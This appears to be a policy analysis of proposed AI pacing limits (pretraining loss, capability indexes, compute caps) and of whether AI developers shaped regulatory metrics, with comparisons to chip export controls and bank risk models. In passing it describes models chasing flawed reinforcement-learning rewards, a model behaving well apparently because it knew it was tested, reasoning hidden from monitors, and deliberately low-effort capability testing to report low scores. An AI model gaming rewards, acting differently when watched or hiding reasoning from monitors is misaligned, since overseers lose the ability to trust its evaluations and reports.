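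Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. They think auditors would probably notice egregious gaming and that the industry could then tighten the standard. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the critique of xAI's policy, considers loss very easy to game. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics are easier to game, unless a company deliberately sabotages its model's performance on a particular dataset.

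Kaplan thinks capability indexes are harder to game in this direction, because customers pay for the skills that benchmarks measure, not for low loss. A company that wanted a low index score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. This argument is convincing for released models, but a pacing limit would mainly matter for unreleased ones, which have no outside customers. A company could make little effort to elicit such a model's capabilities during testing, report a low score, and still get the model's full benefit internally.

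### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, they would take smaller, cheaper base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

He thinks this would be riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, heavy training in it can teach the model to chase scores or misbehave. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report, says Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

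Kaplan also published misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that had entered post-training together. Lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67. Models with stronger pretraining apparently behaved better.

He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison also doesn't directly test his prediction, because it shows the effect of a stronger base model, while the danger he describes comes from more reinforcement learning on the same base model. A better experiment would take one base model, vary the amount of reinforcement learning and audit each resulting model.

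Stronger pretraining has its own danger, which Pachocki wants to limit. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan acknowledges this, and also that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He answers that the models used as monitors will improve along with pretraining. On balance he considers it more dangerous to limit only pretraining and leave reinforcement learning unrestricted, though nobody has measured the two risks on a common scale.

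### Kaplan's alternative measures

A few days before Kaplan's article, Don't Worry About the Vase had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had never named a concrete metric. Kaplan now proposes to keep loss as an early warning and to track several other things alongside it:

- a capability index such as the ECI, measured after all training
- internal tests of how well a model can evade monitoring
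- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved in it

He combines these with two safeguards. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, would test the strongest internal models before release. Developers would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, to leave time for testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently suggested such a delay. On 30 November Amodei also announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

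This set of measures would catch progress like that from GPT-4o to o3, but it lacks some of the advantages of loss. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, but can get an index score only at the end, when the model could already be stolen. The speed-up from AI is even harder to measure, as METR found during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

Kaplan doesn't want to go back to training compute either. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above that figure. By McCandlish's figures, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the trigger in California's SB 53, unless his count leaves out reinforcement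 learning, which the law includes. Since June, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

### Research that continues under a limit

A company that stops at a certain loss can still look for better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the unused discoveries an overhang. Someone could leak or steal them, and a company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly. If OpenAI's research continued at the 2026 pace through a six-month halt, its next model might improve by almost 0.08 at once, nearly three times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This is closer to an upper estimate, because research would probably slow without large training runs to test it on. Kaplan raises the same problem, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

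Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss. They think an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that developers might lift the limit gradually or never. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also covered algorithmic progress in pretraining.

They consider other pacing proposals better. One of them, compute reallocation, would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research, leaving the rest for uses such as safety work or serving customers. This would slow discoveries, including those in reinforcement learning. Stein-Perlman's favourite option is also a cap on compute, because he thinks it's crucial to limit AI research and not only the resulting models.

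Such a cap depends on how it defines capabilities activities. Pretraining experiments would clearly count, and answering customers' questions would not, but some work serves both capabilities and safety. A single reinforcement learning run can make a model both more honest and better at programming, and safety researchers may need a stronger model to study. The definition would also have to cover more than large training runs, since Kaplan says enormous amounts of compute go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. An auditor can measure how long chips ran much more easily than determine what the work was for, so companies would have a reason to relabel projects as safety research.

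A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also weakens as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company cuts that share from 40% to 20%. If its total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the median in Kumar and Manning's forecast for the whole industry, then in about six months it will be using as much compute for this research as it did before the cut, though still half of what it would have used without the cap.

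Reallocating compute also creates an overhang, because a company could move its chips back to capabilities research and progress would jump. Waiting periods for new models, like the one Kaplan supports, build up a stock of capable models that nobody is using yet.

### Which models each limit would stop

The table below applies some invented limits to the published figures.

| Limit | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
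|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's code, 2025 | Stops GPT-4.5, allows o1 and o3 | Unknown |
| Index score of 145, 2025 | Stops o3, allows GPT-4.5 | Allows Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Loss of 0.75 on OpenAI's code, November 2026 | Stops the unreleased model, allows Astra | Unknown |
| Loss of 0.23 on Anthropic's text, November 2026 | Unknown | Stops the newest internal model (0.225), allows Fable 5.2 |
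| Index score of 178, November 2026 | Allows Astra; unreleased model unknown | Stops Fable 5.2 and the newest internal model (186.3) |

In 2025, a limit based on OpenAI's preferred metric would have allowed the company's most capable model, while an index limit would have blocked it. This is partly because the companies' progress sped up at different times. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. An index limit would have constrained OpenAI first and Anthropic about a year later.

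By November 2026, OpenAI's loss was falling steeply towards the range that Pachocki had singled out, so his limit would soon affect his own company. Anthropic had the highest published index scores, so an index limit would probably affect Anthropic first. But its lead over OpenAI among released models was only three points, and part of that could be because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

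The data are consistent with both self-interest and sincere disagreement about which kind of training is more dangerous. OpenAI might favour a limit that doesn't restrict reinforcement learning because the company has gained so much from that training, and Anthropic might oppose a limit on loss because its own loss is falling. But each company also proposed something that could soon restrict it, and each released figures that help its competitors, a drawback that Pachocki acknowledged. The data also don't show which company a shared loss limit would stop first, because neither has published its models' loss on the other's test text.

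## Whether developers' interests shaped the metrics

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether to limit pretraining loss, and each has a commercial stake in the answer. AI developers also have a stake in most of the metrics in use, because they proposed them, helped set the numbers or do the measuring. Critics often conclude that the industry has arranged the rules to suit itself, but this requires different evidence to show that developers influenced the rules, that they benefited and that they intended to benefit.

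A developer has influence if the metric or the number would have been different without the developer's involvement. Good evidence would be a draft that changed after the developer asked for the change. A developer benefits if the metric leaves it better off than a realistic alternative would. Being exempt doesn't prove benefit, since every threshold exempts somebody. Intent means that the developer pushed for the metric because of the benefit. Outsiders rarely see the internal documents that would prove intent, but they can check whether a company still supports a metric once it starts to hurt the company.

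A start-up may benefit from a revenue test it never asked for, and a large company may sincerely propose a metric that later blocks its own best model. None of this shows that the public is worse off. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. That definition excludes both good rules suggested by companies and bad rules that officials came up with on their own.

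### Who proposed, set and measured each metric

| Metric | Who proposed it | Who set the number | Who measures it | Covered or exempt at adoption | Who gained from later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | EU negotiators | EU negotiators | The provider | Covered GPT-4 and probably Gemini; nearly all others exempt | Companies that distil or fine-tune models, through the 2025 guidelines |
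| US, 10^26 FLOP | A 2023 paper whose co-authors included developers' staff | The White House, then state legislators | The developer | Covered no existing model | Companies with revenue of $500 million or less |
| xAI's 50% limit on MASK | xAI | xAI | xAI | Grok 4 passed; a coding model failed a week later | xAI, which removed the limit |
| METR's time horizon | METR | Nobody, as it has no trigger | METR | Nobody | Nobody |
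| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR reviewing | No model had crossed it | Anthropic, which replaced a promised pause with a list of plans |
| OpenAI's biology and cyber thresholds | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, with some outside testers | OpenAI treated no model as High until 2025 | OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from the framework |
| US federal review | The White House | Officials, in secret | The government | Secret | Unknown |
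| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | Nobody yet | Each company | Would soon affect OpenAI's own models | No changes yet |

Companies wrote their own policies, so they obviously influenced the metrics, but their responses to unfavorable results are more informative. xAI removed its limit within a year of breaking it. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic treated thresholds as met even when the evidence was unclear enough to argue otherwise.

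Those decisions are hard to explain if the two companies chose the metrics only for convenience. But both companies controlled what happened next, and Anthropic may have lost less by admitting that it had met the threshold than it would have by pausing, as it had originally promised.

In the EU, the best-known lobbying came from Mistral, which opposed binding rules for models. Clark guessed in 2024 that training the company's recent Mistral-Large model had cost more than the roughly $10 million that reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold cost at the time. He works for a competitor and was estimating cost, not compute, but if he is right, Mistral soon exceeded the threshold. A threshold designed to exempt the company would have been set higher.

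In the United States, developers' staff helped write the paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, a level no model had reached. Developers may therefore have influenced the White House's threshold, though the White House never explained where its number came from. The later changes mostly helped other companies. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz considered the bill severely weakened by the switch to a cost test. Developers would have assessed the cost themselves, and the $100 million figure would have risen with inflation.

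SB 53's revenue test, which a California Assembly committee added to spare start-ups, also favours smaller companies rather than the large ones that critics usually suspect of writing the rules. *More on SB 53* points out that economists generally dislike such tests because they impose different costs on companies that do the same thing.

It can be hard to tell who benefits from a compute threshold, as a dispute in late 2026 shows. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned on 30 November that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers and favor better-funded companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had earlier called for federal legislation. Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

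Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which could cover Claude models that California's threshold does not. It could bind Anthropic and still hurt poorer rivals more, because they have less money to spend on compliance. The harm to them would depend mainly on how the law defined a large developer.

### Research on industry influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Two of the experts were current or former congressional staffers, and the rest came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers asked what the public interest in AI regulation was and what the industry wanted. They then showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

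Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, industry influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Choosing a metric is one way to set the agenda. One researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main measure of AI ethics, although it captures very little of the harm. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more.

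Most interviewees nevertheless did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep out competitors. Only three discussed using policy to affect competition, and one thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out rivals.

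The interviews contain one claim directly about a compute threshold. A researcher at a European think tank said industry had tried to raise the thresholds in the AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. This is evidence of attempted influence, but the EU adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and hasn't raised it since.

The study's sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Showing the experts a list of mechanisms may have prompted them to mention ones they wouldn't have thought of. They were describing a period before any of the laws took effect, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already happened.

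Later studies have tried to count cases of influence instead of asking people about it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contested interpretations of existing law. The count measures what journalists reported around four prominent events, not how often companies succeeded. It also shows little about technical thresholds, which journalists rarely cover.

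Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined a more routine channel, the public comments that US agencies invite on possible rules. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

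Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than those from universities and civil society groups, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with it. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work, but when they cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

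Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little evidence of capture through information. They couldn't observe private meetings or lobbying, where Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought much of the influence happened. A single widely read paper that suggests a threshold of 10^26 could also matter more than hundreds of comments. Citation counts don't show which comments changed a rule. In an analysis of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues mention, about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

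### The rival explanation

The metrics might be much the same if developers had no selfish motives. In 2023, officials wanted to identify the most capable models before release. They had no dangerous-capability tests of their own, and the people who knew how to build such tests mostly worked for developers. Given the practical advantages of training compute, anyone who wanted a workable rule would have considered it, whoever suggested it first.

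The strongest evidence for this explanation is that people with less to gain reached similar conclusions. The study for the European Commission's research centre concluded that compute was preferable for identifying frontier models, and the experts who advised California accepted it as an inexpensive first screen. The federal review in 2026 also supports this explanation. Because the National Security Agency has its own hacking expertise, the government had people who could do the measuring and could choose a test that developers don't control.

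Regulators' dependence on developers' expertise can also give developers influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the companies that have the knowledge, and that these companies have interests of their own. Companies can also keep officials dependent by withholding information. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, when disclosing such details was still normal. If regulators can only use what they can measure, companies' disclosure decisions partly determine which metrics regulators can use.

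If officials simply chose what they could measure, the rules should change after adoption as measurement improves. If companies shaped the rules for their own benefit, the rules should change when a metric starts to constrain them. xAI's removal of its limits fits the second explanation. The EU's threshold doesn't, since it hasn't been raised even though many more models have crossed it. It doesn't fit the first very well either, because experts have been proposing improvements for years. Slow institutions may explain the unchanged threshold better than either theory.

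Developers also disagree with each other, so it is harder to speak of a single industry interest. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws on Hooker's essay to argue against relying on compute. Cohere points out that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation, for example for low birth weight or the risk that an aircraft hits an obstacle, because direct evidence links the measurement to the harm. It considers the link between compute and risk too weak for compute thresholds to work as well.

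Cohere wrote that no existing model was likely to meet the compute thresholds then in place. A few models already met the EU's, but the statement suggests that Cohere was criticising rules it thought didn't cover its own models. Some of the alternatives it proposed could have covered them. Cohere may still have expected to cross the thresholds later, or hoped that a more complicated proposal would delay regulation. The primer doesn't show whether either was true.

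### Safety scores that improve without safety work

A developer can also benefit from a metric without lobbying for it, if the score improves as a side effect of building stronger models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this is among safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

They first combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark matched the ranking by capability, using Spearman's formula

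correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
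|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Overseeing models on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

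A company could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model, but more capable models did worse on the sycophancy test. The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a language benchmark, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. A developer reporting the Brier score would appear to make steady progress on calibration as its models became more accurate.

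Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had reported part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues describe the reporting as a mistake, and their study does not show that any developer chose a benchmark to mislead.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still be a useful measure of safety, since stronger models may really be safer in some respects. The study may also overstate the problem by including tests such as QuALITY that researchers use to study oversight but that mainly measure reading comprehension. High correlation is a problem when a company uses the score to show that a model is safe enough to release, but not when the score is used for a capability threshold, where it is supposed to rise with ability.

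Richard Ren later led the team that built MASK, the test of lying that xAI used. The team found that larger models knew more but weren't more honest, so xAI couldn't expect to meet its 50% limit just by scaling up. In that respect, xAI had picked a better safety metric than most.

The same concern applies to the misalignment scores that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in December 2026. The four models' scores were in the same order as their base models' strength, a rank correlation of 100%. With only four models, that would happen by chance one time in 24.

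### Nvidia's A800 and H800

Chip export controls provide a clear example of a company designing a product to fit a threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a limit on computing performance and a limit on the speed of data exchange with other chips. The data limit was 600 gigabytes a second, the speed of Nvidia's A100.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It then did the same with the H800, a version of its faster H100. This was legal, and Nvidia openly presented the A800 as a chip that met the government's test. In October 2023 the department replaced the data limit with new limits on computing performance that covered both chips, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them. DeepSeek trained V3, the efficient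 model that stayed well below the EU's threshold, on 2,048 H800s.

Both the benefit and the intent are clear in this case. But the government chose the metric, so the episode is evidence of how companies respond to a threshold rather than how they shape one.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that plans a training run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under 10^25. The smaller run would usually make the model less capable, whereas Nvidia kept the A100's full computing speed and reduced only its data transfer speed. A developer could get closer to what Nvidia did by distilling an existing model, because the EU doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. The American government also closed the loophole Nvidia used in a year, while the EU hasn't changed its threshold since 2023.

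### German banks and their risk models

Banking offers better evidence of what happens when regulated companies measure their own risk. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, a bank could calculate how much capital it needed using either fixed percentages or its own model's estimate of each loan's risk. A lower estimated chance of default meant a lower capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2022) studied how this worked in Germany.

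Behn and colleagues could separate the effect of the incentive from ordinary mistakes because supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's risk estimates therefore affected its capital requirement for some loans but not others. Many firms also borrowed from several banks, which made it possible to compare estimates of the same firm's chance of default, in the same year, made with and without a reason to keep the estimate low.

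Banks' estimates of a firm's chance of default were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on those estimates. An estimate of 1%, for example, would fall to between 0.71% and 0.78%. Actual losses on the loans with lower estimates were similar to or higher than losses on the other loans. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with lower estimates, which suggests that they knew about the risk. If capital requirements had reflected real default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

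Underreporting was worse among banks that were short of capital, and for loans on which a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. The errors were largest for new loans, so banks didn't simply lower the figures for existing loans when the new rules began to apply to them. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. Banks seem to have used the freedom the rules gave them, and their estimates were least reliable where they had the most of it.

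Large banks gained the most. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study adopted their own models, because doing so was expensive. Those 45 increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. The rule's complexity was enough to favour companies that could afford specialists, whether or not anyone intended it to.

This resembles frontier safety frameworks more than compute thresholds. When Anthropic estimates how much AI has accelerated its research, or OpenAI judges whether test results warrant a High rating, the company that would bear the burden also does the measuring. The study suggests that a cruder rule can work better when misreporting is hard to detect, which supports keeping compute as a filter even though it is a poor measure of danger.

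The comparison is limited because AI companies also want high scores to attract customers, while a bank had little reason to exaggerate its borrowers' risk to the regulator. German supervisors could also eventually compare thousands of estimates with actual defaults, but AI regulators have no similar record of catastrophes.

Researchers could still borrow the method by comparing measurements that trigger a duty with measurements of the same thing that don't. For the EU's threshold, they could count the models just below and just above 10^25 FLOP. If developers ignored the threshold, about as many models should fall between 9 and 10 × 10^24 as between 10 and 11 × 10^24. A large excess just below it would suggest that developers were planning around the rule. This would be hard to test now, because providers don't have to notify the Commission about models below 10^25, and developers often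 keep the parameter and token counts secret.
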